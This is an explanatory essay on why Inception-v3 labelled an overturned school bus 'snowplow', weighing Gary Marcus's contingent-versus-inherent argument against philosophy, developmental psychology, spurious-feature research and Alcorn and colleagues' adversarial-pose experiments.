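# Contingent associations and inherent properties in image classifiers: why a network called a school bus a snowplow

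## The snowplow mistake and how an image classifier works

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list of categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers train them by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the program labels a large set of example photographs correctly, rather than by writing rules for what a bus looks like. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) gave one such network, Google's Inception-v3, a photograph from the Internet of a school bus overturned on a snowy road, and the network labelled it "snowplow".

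Inception-v3 could generally classify school buses correctly. It labeled a front view of an upright one "school bus" with a confidence score of 1.0, the maximum, after rounding. Alcorn and colleagues report that it labeled the overturned bus "snowplow" with a score of 0.92, so no other label was close.

Weeks later Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a long-standing sceptic about how far neural networks can go, used the picture to argue that networks have trouble telling contingent associations from inherent properties. He called snow a contingent association of the category "snowplow" because it often appears with snowplows, but a snowplow parked in a dry depot in July is still a snowplow. He called the plow an inherent property because it belongs to the category itself.

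### Marcus's argument

The argument comes near the end of *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an essay Marcus wrote for the magazine Nautilus after a quarrel on Twitter with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They disagreed about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large collections of data. Marcus thought it was very good for perceptual classification, such as recognising syllables or objects, but poor for reasoning and understanding language. The bus example helped his case because the network had failed at object recognition, a task he had already agreed deep learning was good at. He asked why anyone should expect deep learning to manage everyday reasoning if it cannot recognise objects in unusual positions.

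He calls the error "a revealing mistake", apparently because the wrong label has a recognisable source and so shows more than that the system sometimes gets confused. The scene contained snow, which usually accompanies a snowplow, but no plow, which is what makes a vehicle a snowplow. A system that distinguished contingent associations from inherent properties would presumably not have let snow stand in for a missing plow. He therefore concludes that networks are "challenged in making a fundamental distinction known to all philosophers".

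Marcus adds that similar cases already existed, such as a 3-D printed baseball that a classifier labelled "espresso". Its makers had designed it to cause the error, so a defender of deep learning could dismiss it as contrived, but that objection doesn't apply to the bus. By Marcus's account, LeCun compared the oddly posed vehicles to Picasso paintings, and Marcus replied that the column of pictures that included the bus contained only real photographs.

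Marcus writes in the Nautilus essay that snowplows ought to have plows "other things being equal", and he allows that someone may have dismantled the thing. An inherent property in this sense is therefore not a strict requirement. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that a plow should bear on the label in a way that snow does not. He is not complaining that the network failed to apply a definition ("no plow, therefore no snowplow").

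The essay moves between this diagnosis and a different one. Alcorn and colleagues had attributed the errors to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning images unlike the ones the network trained on. Marcus quotes them with approval and links their result to his own work from 1998, in which he argued that the neural networks of the time could not generalise outside the space of their training examples. That claim is about unfamiliar inputs in general, and snow plays no special role in it. A network might mislabel an overturned bus on bare asphalt just because its training photographs hardly ever showed a bus in that position. The 1998 diagnosis would explain that error even though no contingent association was involved.

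Marcus's remedy, adding symbols to deep learning, follows mostly from the older diagnosis. For him, a symbol is a code that stands for something. A program can apply one rule to every symbol of a given type, as algebra applies *x* = *y* + 2 to any value of *y*, including values that never came up in training. He called for "gradient descent plus symbols, not gradient descent alone". Gradient descent is the procedure that tunes a network's internal numbers. As evidence he cited a hybrid system by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette of DeepMind. It did far better than a purely neural system on the counting game Fizz-Buzz, but he offered no example of a hybrid that could recognise an overturned bus.

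Marcus used the bus again in later writing, this time mainly to illustrate unreliability on unusual inputs. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), it was an example of what he called "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases and fails, somewhat unpredictably, in others that look much the same. His caption mentions both the orientation of the bus and its context. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), again for Nautilus, he mentioned the bus briefly in a passage on outliers, inputs that differ substantially from the training data, alongside an apple that a system labelled "iPod" because of a piece of paper with that word on it. He did not bring up the philosophers' distinction in either discussion of the bus, perhaps only for lack of space. But that distinction made the 2018 argument more than a complaint about unreliability, and it is also the part that needs the most evidence.

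### From pixels to a label

Judging that evidence takes some idea of what happens between the photograph and the word "snowplow".

A colour photograph enters the network as numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel, so a picture 300 pixels wide and 300 high becomes 270,000 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. Units in early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in later layers respond to larger patterns such as wheels or windows. Researchers call these patterns features, and nobody specifies them in advance. In slides for a talk about their paper, Alcorn and colleagues say that a network learns its weights. The features result from those weights.

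The last layer turns features into one score per class, which researchers call a logit. If $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are the strengths of the final features in a given photograph, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = w_{k1}h_1 + w_{k2}h_2 + \dots + w_{km}h_m + b_k$$

with a weight $w$ for every pairing of a class and a feature, plus a constant $b_k$. A feature that responds to plow blades can carry a positive weight for "snowplow", and so can a feature that responds to snow. The sum treats them alike. Nothing in the formula marks one as part of the vehicle and the other as scenery, so if a network respects the difference, it does so through the particular weights it has learned.

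Logits can take any value. A function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The 0.92 for "snowplow" is a softmax output. Inception-v3 has 1,000 classes, but three are enough to show how softmax works. The logits below are invented for illustration.

| Case | Logits: school bus, snowplow, garbage truck | Probabilities: school bus, snowplow, garbage truck |
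|---|---|---|
| Upright bus | 8, 4, 1 | 0.981, 0.018, 0.001 |
| Evidence for "school bus" collapses | 1, 4, 1 | 0.045, 0.909, 0.045 |
| Evidence for "snowplow" surges | 8, 10.3, 1 | 0.091, 0.909, under 0.001 |

For the upright bus, $e^8$ is about 2,981, $e^4$ about 54.6 and $e^1$ about 2.7. They add up to roughly 3,038, and 2,981 divided by 3,038 gives 0.981.

The other two rows show two ways "snowplow" can win. In the first, the evidence for "school bus" drops sharply. The logit for "snowplow" stays at 4, as it was for the upright bus, but its probability rises from 0.018 to 0.909 because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the bottom row, the bus evidence is intact, and something in the picture, perhaps snow, has pushed the logit for "snowplow" above the one for "school bus". The winning label and its probability are the same in both rows, so a reader who sees a score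 of 0.92 under a photograph can't tell which of these happened, or in what mixture.

Some class always gets the highest probability, since the probabilities sum to 1 and the list has no entry for "none of these". Engineers can build a classifier that gives no label when an input is unlike its training data. Alcorn and colleagues discuss this option but think it is wrong for an overturned bus. The bus still belongs to a class the network has learned, so it should get the correct label, and a self-driving car needs at least an estimate of what is in the road ahead.

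Forced choice explains only part of the result. With 999 other classes instead of two, a class needs a logit well above the others to reach a probability of 0.92. If all the other logits had been equal, the "snowplow" logit would have had to exceed them by about 9.3. The drop in the "school bus" score can explain why the right answer lost, but something in the photograph almost certainly favoured "snowplow" over "tow truck", "garbage truck" and the other classes. Snow is the obvious candidate, though the vehicle's bulk, its colour and the road are also possible.

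The weights come from training. Engineers start with random weights, feed in a labelled photograph and compute a penalty, usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label. In the table, the penalty is 0.02 for the upright bus and 3.1 for the bus whose evidence has dropped sharply. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the penalty would change with each weight, and gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty. Engineers repeat this over the whole dataset many times. The only guidance is the label, which gives one category for the entire picture without outlining the vehicle or stating that snowplows have plows.

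Inception-v3 learned from ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, including "school bus" and "snowplow". A typical class has around 1,300 images. A network could score well on these images by memorising them, so engineers test it on photographs held back from training. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 of these. Inception-v3 ranks the correct label first for 77.45% of ImageNet test photographs, which is a respectable score with 1,000 possible labels.

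The held-back photographs come from the same source as the training ones, so the score measures only how well the network does on similar photographs. Alcorn and colleagues observe that the dataset reflects the tastes of the people who took the pictures. If training photographs of snowplows mostly contain snow, then so do the test photographs, and a network that relies on snow will lose little accuracy on the test. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, the computer scientist Sara Beery called simple categorisation of the ImageNet type "pretty much solved", but described generalisation to data outside the training distribution as one of the biggest open challenges in machine learning.

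### What the photograph leaves open

Alcorn and colleagues attribute the label to the pose of the bus, never to the snow. They ran their main tests on computer-generated objects against a plain background, so snow could not have affected those results. Marcus's reading requires that the snow mattered, but he had only one photograph and no version of it without the snow. The direct test would keep the bus in the same pose and change the road.

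Even a clear yes would not show how much networks in general rely on such cues. Marcus wrote that a healthy field would stop everything on discovering a systematic class of errors like this one. But Alcorn and colleagues systematically documented errors related to an object's pose, whereas Marcus's diagnosis concerns its surroundings. Supporting his diagnosis takes experiments that separate many kinds of object from the places where people usually photograph them.

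His conclusion also goes further than reliance on surroundings, because he wrote of a distinction that networks have difficulty making. Suppose a network has one feature for plow blades and another for snow, and the final sum gives weight to both. This network has the information needed to make the distinction but does not use it, and different training might change that. In another network, the layers might have merged blades and snow into a single feature, so the last layer could not separate them. Both networks could label the overturned bus "snowplow" with a score of 0.92.

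## What makes a property inherent to a category

Marcus thought every philosopher knew the distinction between inherent properties and contingent associations. It resembles an old philosophical distinction between essential and accidental properties. But philosophers draw that older distinction in two ways, and under one of them a snowplow's plow and the snow are both accidental.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* distinguishes two senses of "essential property", which it labels "modal" and "whatness". In the modal sense, an essential property is one that a thing must have, and an accidental property is one that it has but could lack. Socrates was a philosopher but might have become an architect, so being a philosopher is accidental to him. In the whatness sense, an essential property helps answer the question "What is it?" This sense is much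 older. It matters in many Socratic dialogues and is central to Aristotle's metaphysics.

The two senses agree so often that people confuse them. In 1994 the philosopher Kit Fine published examples where they differ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Socrates could not have been the Eiffel Tower, so being distinct from it is modally essential to him. Yet nobody who asked what Socrates is would accept that as part of the answer. So even a correlation that could not fail doesn't show that a property is part of what a thing is.

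Marcus, though, was talking about a category, not an individual. It is necessary that all bachelors are unmarried, but Michael, who is a bachelor, could still marry and stop being one. Likewise, a truck can lose its plow and still be a truck, but the question is whether it is still a snowplow. Marcus allowed that a dismantled snowplow can be, so under the modal test neither the plow nor the snow is inherent to the category. If his distinction between them is to hold despite this exception, it has to be something closer to the whatness sense.

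W. V. Quine doubted that it makes sense to ask what is essential to a thing apart from how someone describes it. A person who is both a mathematician and a cyclist seems essentially rational and only accidentally two-legged when described as a mathematician, and the reverse when described as a cyclist. A truck that pushes snow in January and hauls gravel in June raises the same puzzle. Essentialists reply that it makes sense to ask what a thing itself could have lacked, whatever people call it. This dispute mostly doesn't matter for image classifiers, because the label supplies the description, so the question is always whether a feature is inherent to a labeled category, such as snowplows.

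### Three difficulties

Some categories may have no inherent property. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for something that all games share and concluded that there is nothing. As *Games and Family Resemblances* summarises, he found many similarities that overlap and criss-cross, like the build, eye colour and gait that run through a family without every member having all of them. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, thinks philosophers should drop the notion but does not dispute that only various similarities unite games.

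If everyday categories are often held together by overlapping similarities, as Wittgenstein argued games are, a classifier that adds up many weak cues is not obviously doing anything wrong. A weighted sum of features might suit such a category better than a strict definition. But Wittgenstein was describing similarities between the games themselves, whereas a classifier learns from photographs. Photographs of snowplows can resemble one another in ways that snowplows do not, for instance by showing white ground.

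Other categories may have an inherent property that nobody can see. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a cat must be an animal and that water must be made of H₂O molecules. People had to discover these facts by investigation. If the furry things on sofas had turned out to be robots, they would have looked the same. The inherent property of a natural kind may therefore never be visible in an image. A classifier that relied on whiskers and ignored the sofa would still be using good evidence of the inherent property, rather than the property itself.

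A snowplow is an artefact and has no hidden chemistry to discover. Truxaw and colleagues (2006) report that most researchers who study how people think about artefacts take membership in a category to depend on a shared core function. Using an object often for something doesn't make that its function. *Teleological generics* (2020) gives the example that "cars are for driving" sounds right and "cars are for parking" sounds false, though people park cars as often as they drive them.

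This fits Marcus's exception rather well, since a truck built to push snow is still for pushing snow while its plow is in the workshop. It also complicates his example a little, because the function is defined in terms of snow. Someone who had never heard of snow could not understand what a snowplow is, whereas someone who had never seen red paint could still understand barns, so the connection between snow and snowplows is more than a habit of photographers. Still, the function requires only that the vehicle be *for* moving snow, not that any snow be present, and a photograph can show only what is present. The plow probably feels inherent because it is the visible part that moves the snow.

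### Principled and statistical connections

Psychologists draw a version of this distinction that allows exceptions. Prasada and Dillingham (2006), in *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*, ran six experiments on how people relate a kind of thing to its properties. They argue that people represent a "principled connection" between dogs and having four legs, but not between dogs and being brown. When a connection is principled, people expect members of the kind to have the property generally, accept the kind as an explanation of it ("it has four legs because it's a dog"), and think a member *should* have it.

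A property can be common in a category without being inherent to it. Most people would agree that barns are red and that dogs wear collars, but these connections are only statistical. In studies of this distinction, experimenters might point at a dog, ask why it has four legs, and have adults rate on a seven-point scale how natural the answer "because it's a dog" is. Adults rated "because it's a barn" as a significantly less natural explanation of why a barn is red.

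In a later study, *The development of principled connections and kind representations*, Haward, Wagner and colleagues (2018) showed a book of photographs to 76 children aged four to seven and to 36 adults. For each of eight kinds of thing, the first page showed a member with a typical property, such as a cow with four legs, and the experimenter asked whether most cows have four legs. The next page showed a member without that property, such as a three-legged cow, and the experimenter asked whether something was wrong with it. Half the participants saw only properties that the researchers took to be principled, such as a watch telling the time. The other half saw only statistical ones, including the yellow of a school bus, the red of a fire truck and the roundness of a plate.

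Participants found something wrong in 68% of the principled cases and 8% of the statistical ones. The four-year-olds distinguished the two kinds of case about as sharply as the adults did.

Haward and colleagues also checked whether the principled properties were simply more common. Participants had accepted the "most" statements about equally often for both sorts of property, but "most" covers anything over half, so the researchers asked another 45 adults for percentages. These adults estimated that the principled properties were more common, at 91% against 70%. The researchers then compared only items with similar estimates. Flying birds, green cucumbers and sharp knives averaged 84%, while rectangular bricks, red fire trucks and yellow school buses averaged 80%. The difference in judgments was almost unchanged, at 67% against 9%. There were only three items on each side, but a four-point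 difference in frequency is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Asking people to explain a property seems to distinguish principled from statistical properties less clearly than asking whether something is wrong. When Haward and colleagues asked a new group of participants why two pictured things had a property, participants cited the kind in 61% of principled trials and 44% of statistical ones. Among adults, the figure for statistical properties was 61%. The researchers suspect that people say "because they're school buses" partly to tell the questioner which category is relevant, since neither "vehicle" nor "bus" would explain the yellow.

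A snowplow without a plow doesn't refute "snowplows have plows", because the general statement already allows for exceptions that have something wrong with them. A three-legged cow doesn't refute "cows have four legs" for the same reason. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on snowplows, but the prediction is that people would say a snowplow without a plow is incomplete or has something wrong with it, and that a snowplow on dry asphalt in July is fine. An inherent property need not even be common. Most ducks lay no eggs, because they are male or too young, but a young adult female that lays none has something wrong with her.

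People extend the pattern to unfamiliar kinds. In an experiment in *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (Haward, 2021), participants who heard that an invented creature "has fur because it is a blick" inferred that a furless blick had something wrong with it. Hearing that almost all blicks have fur did not lead to this inference. This may be the most telling result for Marcus's purposes, since a network trained on labelled photographs gets something much more like "almost all blicks have fur" than "because it is a blick".

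A statistical explanation may still be possible. *Generics and Alternatives* argues that the failure of a simple majority rule doesn't rule out every statistical approach, and defends an account of general statements that combines causes with probabilities. But that account concerns when people accept sentences such as "barns are red", not when they think a barn is defective. How people decide which properties are principled remains an open question. Haward and colleagues say they don't know how a four-year-old comes to treat green as principled for cucumbers and yellow as statistical for school buses.

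A larger difference between these experiments and the snowplow mistake is that the participants already knew what they were looking at. The experimenter made sure they had identified the three-legged animal as a cow before asking what was wrong with it. The results therefore concern how people think about a category once they have recognised a member, and are little evidence of which cues they use to recognise one. A person can know that snow is not part of a snowplow and still use snow to guess what a blurry vehicle on the horizon is.

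### Definitions in machine learning

Researchers who study image classifiers needed definitions simple enough to apply to thousands of photographs. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) defines the core features of a class as those that are "always a part of the object", and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. For example, one feature, apparently mountains, was core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "ski" and "marmot".

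The earlier *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used the phrase "always a part of the object definition". Dropping "definition" changes the meaning, since an object can have parts that don't define it. Both teams asked five crowd workers whether a highlighted visual feature was part of the main object, a separate object or background, and took the majority answer. The workers were therefore judging where the feature was, not whether the object would be defective without it, and they couldn't check whether the feature was always part of the object.

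Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, admit that a proper definition is difficult and build theirs from sets of images. Let $C_k$ be all images that contain an object of class $k$, and let $S$ be all images that contain some feature $s$. The feature is *correlated* with the class when

$$C_k \cap S \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad S \setminus C_k \neq \varnothing$$

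In words, some images contain both the object and the feature, and some contain the feature without the object. Neuhaus and colleagues add that the feature often occurs with the object. The formula alone does not require this, since a single photograph of a snowplow beside a palm tree would satisfy it.

A correlated feature becomes *spurious* when the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. This definition is stricter than Singla and colleagues' because it depends on the network as well as on the world. Snow is certainly correlated with snowplows, but it was spurious for Inception-v3 only if that network learned it as a feature of snowplows. A spurious feature becomes *harmful* when it is enough to trigger the label in an image that contains no object of the class.

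Harm can take two forms. In a "spurious class extension", the network applies a label to images outside the class, as when it labels a bird feeder with no bird "hummingbird". In a "spurious shared feature", two classes both appear with $s$, but one does so more often, and the network applies that class's label to images of the other. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains. The photograph of the bus belongs to $C_{\text{school bus}} \cap S_{\text{snow}}$. If snow did produce the label, and some training photographs of school buses also contained snow, the mistake came from a spurious shared feature.

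Neither definition asks what happens when the surroundings change. A third one, which comes from causal approaches to learning, starts there. Its guiding thought is that whatever really makes something a snowplow should stay put while seasons, places and photographers vary. Singla and colleagues describe a version of it from invariant risk minimization, a training method: the right features are those for which the same classifier is best in every environment that the data could come from. Write $\Phi(X)$ for the features of an image $X$, $Y$ for its label, and $e$ and $e'$ for any two environments. With the usual training penalty, the condition amounts to

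$$P_e(Y \mid \Phi(X)) = P_{e'}(Y \mid \Phi(X))$$

Suppose a highway department's album has 100 snowy photographs of vehicles, 60 of which show snowplows, and a ski resort's album has 100, of which 2 show snowplows. The probability that a snowy photograph shows a snowplow is 0.6 in the first album and 0.02 in the second, so no single weight on snow is best for both. If the vehicle has a plow blade on the front, the probability is probably close to 1 in both. But this depends on which albums we compare. If we added one from a building site full of bulldozers, a crude "blade" feature would become unstable too, because bulldozers also have blades.

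### Four cases

The table applies these tests to four features. Only one verdict, that a school bus without yellow paint has nothing wrong with it, comes from an experiment. The others come from applying the definitions, and some are arguable.

| Feature and class | Can a member lack it? | Is something wrong with a member that lacks it? | Is it part of the object? | Can it appear without the class? | Does it predict the class in the same way everywhere? |
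|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, snowplow | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Plow blade, snowplow | Yes, if dismantled | Yes | Yes | Yes, detached in a depot | Mostly |
| Yellow paint, school bus | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on a taxi | Only under the same regulations |
| Flame, matchstick | Yes | No | No | Yes, on a candle | No |

The columns for the modal test and the correlated-feature formula contain "yes" in every row, so neither criterion can separate the plow from the snow. Any useful distinction has to come from the other three columns.

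Those three differ on yellow paint. The paint is on the bus, so a crowd worker would presumably call it core, and an image editor who cut out the bus would include it. But the colour is set by regulation, and both children and adults accept a school bus of another colour. Yellow may be a very stable sign of a school bus in photographs from American towns, but it would be useless in a country that paints its school buses white. A feature can thus be part of an object, or even stable across every environment in a dataset, without defining the object.

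A spurious feature can still be useful. Singla and colleagues point out that a bright flame can make a matchstick unrecognizable while still being evidence that one is there. They want a network to use other features in the image when the core features are not visible. Snow could likewise help identify a snowplow half hidden in the spray it throws up. Both features are also tied to the object's purpose, since matches are made to produce flames and snowplows to clear snow. Using them is reasonable when the object is hard to see, but the school bus was in plain view and had no plow.

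Most experiments on classifiers use the part-of-the-object sense because an annotator can point at a part and an experimenter can cut it out or cover it with noise. A finding that a network relies on spurious features therefore describes where in the picture its evidence lies. Marcus's use of "inherent" requires the other sense, in which a member of the category that lacks the property has something wrong with it, and masking pixels can't measure that directly. Snow is not inherent to a snowplow in either sense, so proof that a network relied on snow would support Marcus in both. Yellow paint is inherent to a school bus only in the first sense, since it is part of the bus but a school bus without it has nothing wrong with it. A network could ignore every background and still treat the paint as what makes something a school bus.

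## The school bus in strange poses

A classifier that ignored every background could still fail on an overturned bus because of the bus's pose. To measure the effect of pose alone, Alcorn and colleagues set computer models of familiar objects against an empty background, turned them in every direction, and recorded how Inception-v3 classified them.

### Searching for poses that fail

The team bought about 100 3-D models from online marketplaces and kept the best 30, all of objects that belong to ImageNet classes and that a self-driving car might encounter. Twenty were vehicles, including the school bus, a cab and a garbage truck. The other ten included a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. Each model is a mesh of flat triangles (6,244 of them for the bus) with a detailed image of the object's surface wrapped around it. A program called a renderer turns the mesh into a picture,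 given the object's position, the camera, the lighting and the background.

They kept only 3D models that Inception-v3 could recognise from ordinary views. To check this, they stood each object upright, turned it around its vertical axis in steps of 30 degrees, and rendered it at three distances, for 36 views of each object. Across all 30 objects, the network ranked the correct label first in 83.23% of these views, slightly better than it does on ImageNet photographs. The renders also looked realistic. The team matched 56 renders to photographs of the same make of object in the same pose, and the network gave both pictures the same top label in 71.43% of the pairs.

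Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three of them move it sideways, up or down, and nearer or farther. The other three rotate it. For a bus facing the camera, yaw turns it as if it were rounding a corner, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. Write $\mathbf{w}$ for these six numbers, $\phi$ for everything else the renderer needs, and $R(\mathbf{w};\phi)$ for the resulting picture. If $f_t$ is the probability the network gives to some wrong label $t$, the search is for

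$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} f_t(R(\mathbf{w};\phi))$$

It searches for the pose that makes the network most confident of a chosen wrong label, such as "garbage truck", while the object's shape and paint, the lighting and the background stay the same. An adversarial pose is one that makes the network mislabel an unaltered object.

The simplest way to search is to try poses at random. The alternative is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains a network, except that here it adjusts the pose and leaves the network's weights alone. An ordinary renderer offers no formula for how the picture changes as the bus turns, so Alcorn and colleagues estimated the change by finite differences. They nudged one number slightly up and slightly down and compared the results:

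$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}$$

Here $L$ is the penalty $-\ln f_t$, which is small when the network gives the wrong label a high probability, and $h$ is 0.001. They estimated the slope for every number, moved the pose a small step in the direction that lowered the penalty, and repeated this 100 times.

The researchers used as targets the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had most often produced for each object, so they already knew that some pose would produce each one. Random search hit the target in a median of 78% of attempts, and finite differences in 92%. The gap may be partly due to the extra computation, since finite differences need many renders for every step. A third method, which used a renderer built to supply gradients directly, succeeded in only 32% because its gradients were noisy. Even the random-search result matters for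 the snowplow question, because it shows that changing only the pose can often steer the network to a *particular* wrong label.

### Three million buses

For their main measurement, the team drew positions and rotations at random, without choosing a target, and made a million renders of each object under each of three lighting settings (bright, medium and dark). Inception-v3 correctly labelled a median of 3.09% of the renders per object. The figure was 3.48% for the school bus. Accuracy was lowest for the jeep, at 0.29%, and highest for the umbrella, at 49.88%. It was low under all three lighting settings.

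The wrong labels varied widely. Across the 30 objects, 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes came up at least once. A typical object received 240 different wrong labels, even counting only those with a probability of at least 0.7. In the paper's opening figure, the network labels one render of the school bus a "garbage truck" with a score of 0.99, which is a reasonable mistake, and another a "punching bag" with a score of 1.0.

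Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that a fire truck needs to rotate only "a little bit" for the network to label it a school bus. To measure how small a change was enough, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses of each object that the network had labelled correctly. They then changed one of the six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for each. A new pitch made the label wrong 83% of the time, a new roll 81% and a new yaw 69%. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw. Moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error.

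The starting poses were ones from the random search that the network had labelled correctly, and some may already have been close to failing. The result therefore doesn't show that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable when it tips by 8 degrees. In the ordinary views, the network still labelled most of the pictures correctly when the team turned upright objects through a full circle.

### What the 97% figure measures

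According to the paper's abstract, networks misclassify 97% of the pose space of objects they readily recognise in their canonical poses, the views from which people usually photograph them. That figure depends heavily on which poses the team sampled.

The object's depth varied over 28 units, while the ordinary views placed it between 4 and 8 units from the camera, so at most a seventh of the random renders were at an ordinary distance. At the far end, the object was at least 3.5 times as far away as in any ordinary view and covered at most about a twelfth as much of the image. Only its centre had to be inside the frame, so parts of a nearby bus could be cut off.

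The rotations matter even more. The team sampled all three angles evenly around the full circle. If "upright" means tilted no more than 30 degrees in either pitch or roll, only about one render in 18 shows an upright object, and fewer than 1% show one at an ordinary distance. A network that recognised all of those views and no others would score worse than Inception-v3 did. So we can infer little from the 97% about how often a camera on a real road would run into this problem.

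But small or badly framed objects don't explain all the failures. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on five balls, and the error rates for three soccer balls were only 4%, 4% and 5%. A ball looks much the same from every side, so the search mostly varied its distance and its place in the frame. The error rates were 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, but many of those labels were near misses such as "golf ball". A soccer ball's pattern may be unusually easy to recognise from afar, but the comparison still suggests that orientation causes most of the errors on vehicles. The network's confident errors were also spread fairly evenly over all distances.

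The ordinary views had a white background and the random ones a greyish one, so the comparison between 83% and 3% isn't perfectly matched either. I doubt this matters much, because the single-number changes described above caused failures even when the background stayed the same.

In their conclusion, Alcorn and colleagues call classifying an arbitrary pose an "ill-posed task", but elsewhere in the paper they say that unusual poses of known objects should get correct labels. These statements conflict only if both apply to every pose. A distant bus seen from directly below might be unrecognisable to anyone, whereas a bus lying on its side a few metres away would not be. The paper reports that people can recognise many of the misclassified renders, but it doesn't give the proportion. Later work, including *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), tested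 people directly.

### Other networks and extra training

Other networks also mislabelled objects in these poses. For each object, the team selected 1,350 renders that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. AlexNet, an older network, got a median of 99.9% of them wrong, and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong.

These numbers are less striking than they look, because AlexNet also failed on 99.67% of *random* poses of the same objects. Choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference to its failure rate. The wrong labels are more informative. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%, so the networks share the weakness but mostly make different mistakes. Another classifier might well have failed on the overturned bus without calling it a snowplow.

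Alcorn and colleagues also tested YOLOv3, an object detector that draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture and labels them. Its training photographs came from a different dataset, MS COCO, which has only 80 categories. The team used the 13 objects that had a matching category and that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the adversarial poses.

| Poses shown to YOLOv3 | School bus correct | Average over 13 objects |
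|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upright views | 36 of 36 | 93.8% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 labelled correctly | 18 of 30 | 81.0% |
| Adversarial poses | 4 of 1,350 | 24.5% |

The school bus had the lowest score of all 13 objects on adversarial poses, even though YOLOv3 only had to call it a "bus". One likely explanation is that people rarely photograph buses in such positions, so any dataset would have few examples. Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 ImageNet training images in each object's class for photographs resembling the adversarial poses and found none. This fits the explanation, but they measured similarity using AlexNet's features, so the result depends partly on how a network represents images.

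If missing poses are the problem, adding them to the training data should help. The team retrained AlexNet with 30 extra classes, one per object, each containing 1,300 images of that object in adversarial poses. They then tested it on new random poses and on seven held-out 3-D models from the same classes as seven of the trained ones.

| Objects tested in random poses | Error before | Error after |
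|---|---|---|
| The 30 trained objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven held-out objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The retrained network had learned to recognise these particular models from almost any angle, but very little of this carried over to other models in the same class, which is perhaps unsurprising with only one model per class. The team expected many more models to help, but no public collection was large and detailed enough to try it. In *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, an article for Adobe Research, Kunz (2019) mentions the alternative of training on images taken from the viewpoint of cars and trucks, instead of photographs composed to please people.

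Even the success on trained objects may be partly due to the grey background that all the new images shared. Alcorn and colleagues point out that the network could have used it to tell the 30 new classes from the 1,000 old ones. The researchers had chosen a plain background to keep the surroundings from influencing the label, but in this experiment it may have become a contingent association itself, since a grey background has nothing to do with what a school bus is.

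### Real photographs and Picasso

The team checked in two ways that these failures also occur outside simulation. First, they collected 150 photographs from the Internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each type of object, and made a matching render of each. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders whose photographs looked unlike anything in ImageNet. When the photograph looked ordinary, it labelled about 45% of the renders correctly, so some of its errors on those photographs apparently depended on details missing from the renders. Second, the team filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles, and the network confidently mislabelled some of the frames.

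The 98.3% is good evidence that the renders behave like photographs, but it doesn't separate the effect of pose from that of scenery. To make a matching render, the team erased the object from the photograph and placed the 3-D model in the remaining background, so the render kept both the pose and the surroundings.

Marcus replied to LeCun's Picasso comparison in Nautilus by citing a column of three photographs. They show the school bus, a motor scooter that the network called a "parachute" with a score of 0.54, and a fire truck that it called a "bobsled" with a score of 0.79.

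Marcus's reply works if LeCun meant that the pictures were artificial. LeCun may instead have meant that they were too strange for a failure to count against the network. That seems to me a weak defence of the snowplow label. A Picasso portrait can have an eye in the wrong part of the face, but an overturned bus still has every wheel and window in its proper place relative to the others. Overturned buses are rare, but a self-driving car would need to recognise one after an accident. The Picasso comparison is fairer for some of the random renders, and the remark about ill-posed tasks is roughly an admission of this.

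### Separating the pose from the snow

Earlier research had found that classifiers can sometimes name an object from its surroundings even when the object is no longer in the image. Alcorn and colleagues wanted to study how networks recognise the object itself, so they used a plain background. Their main experiments therefore show that an unusual pose alone can make a network mislabel a school bus.

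They offer no evidence about snow, so Marcus's claim still rests on the one photograph. Even Marcus's later book with Ernest Davis, *Rebooting AI*, captions the picture as a school bus in an "unusual position".

I think the snow in the photograph probably contributed to the "snowplow" label, but the photograph alone can't establish that, because snow-related labels can also appear without snow. One of the rendered motor scooters got the label "bobsled" with a score of 1.0, though its picture contained no snow or ice.

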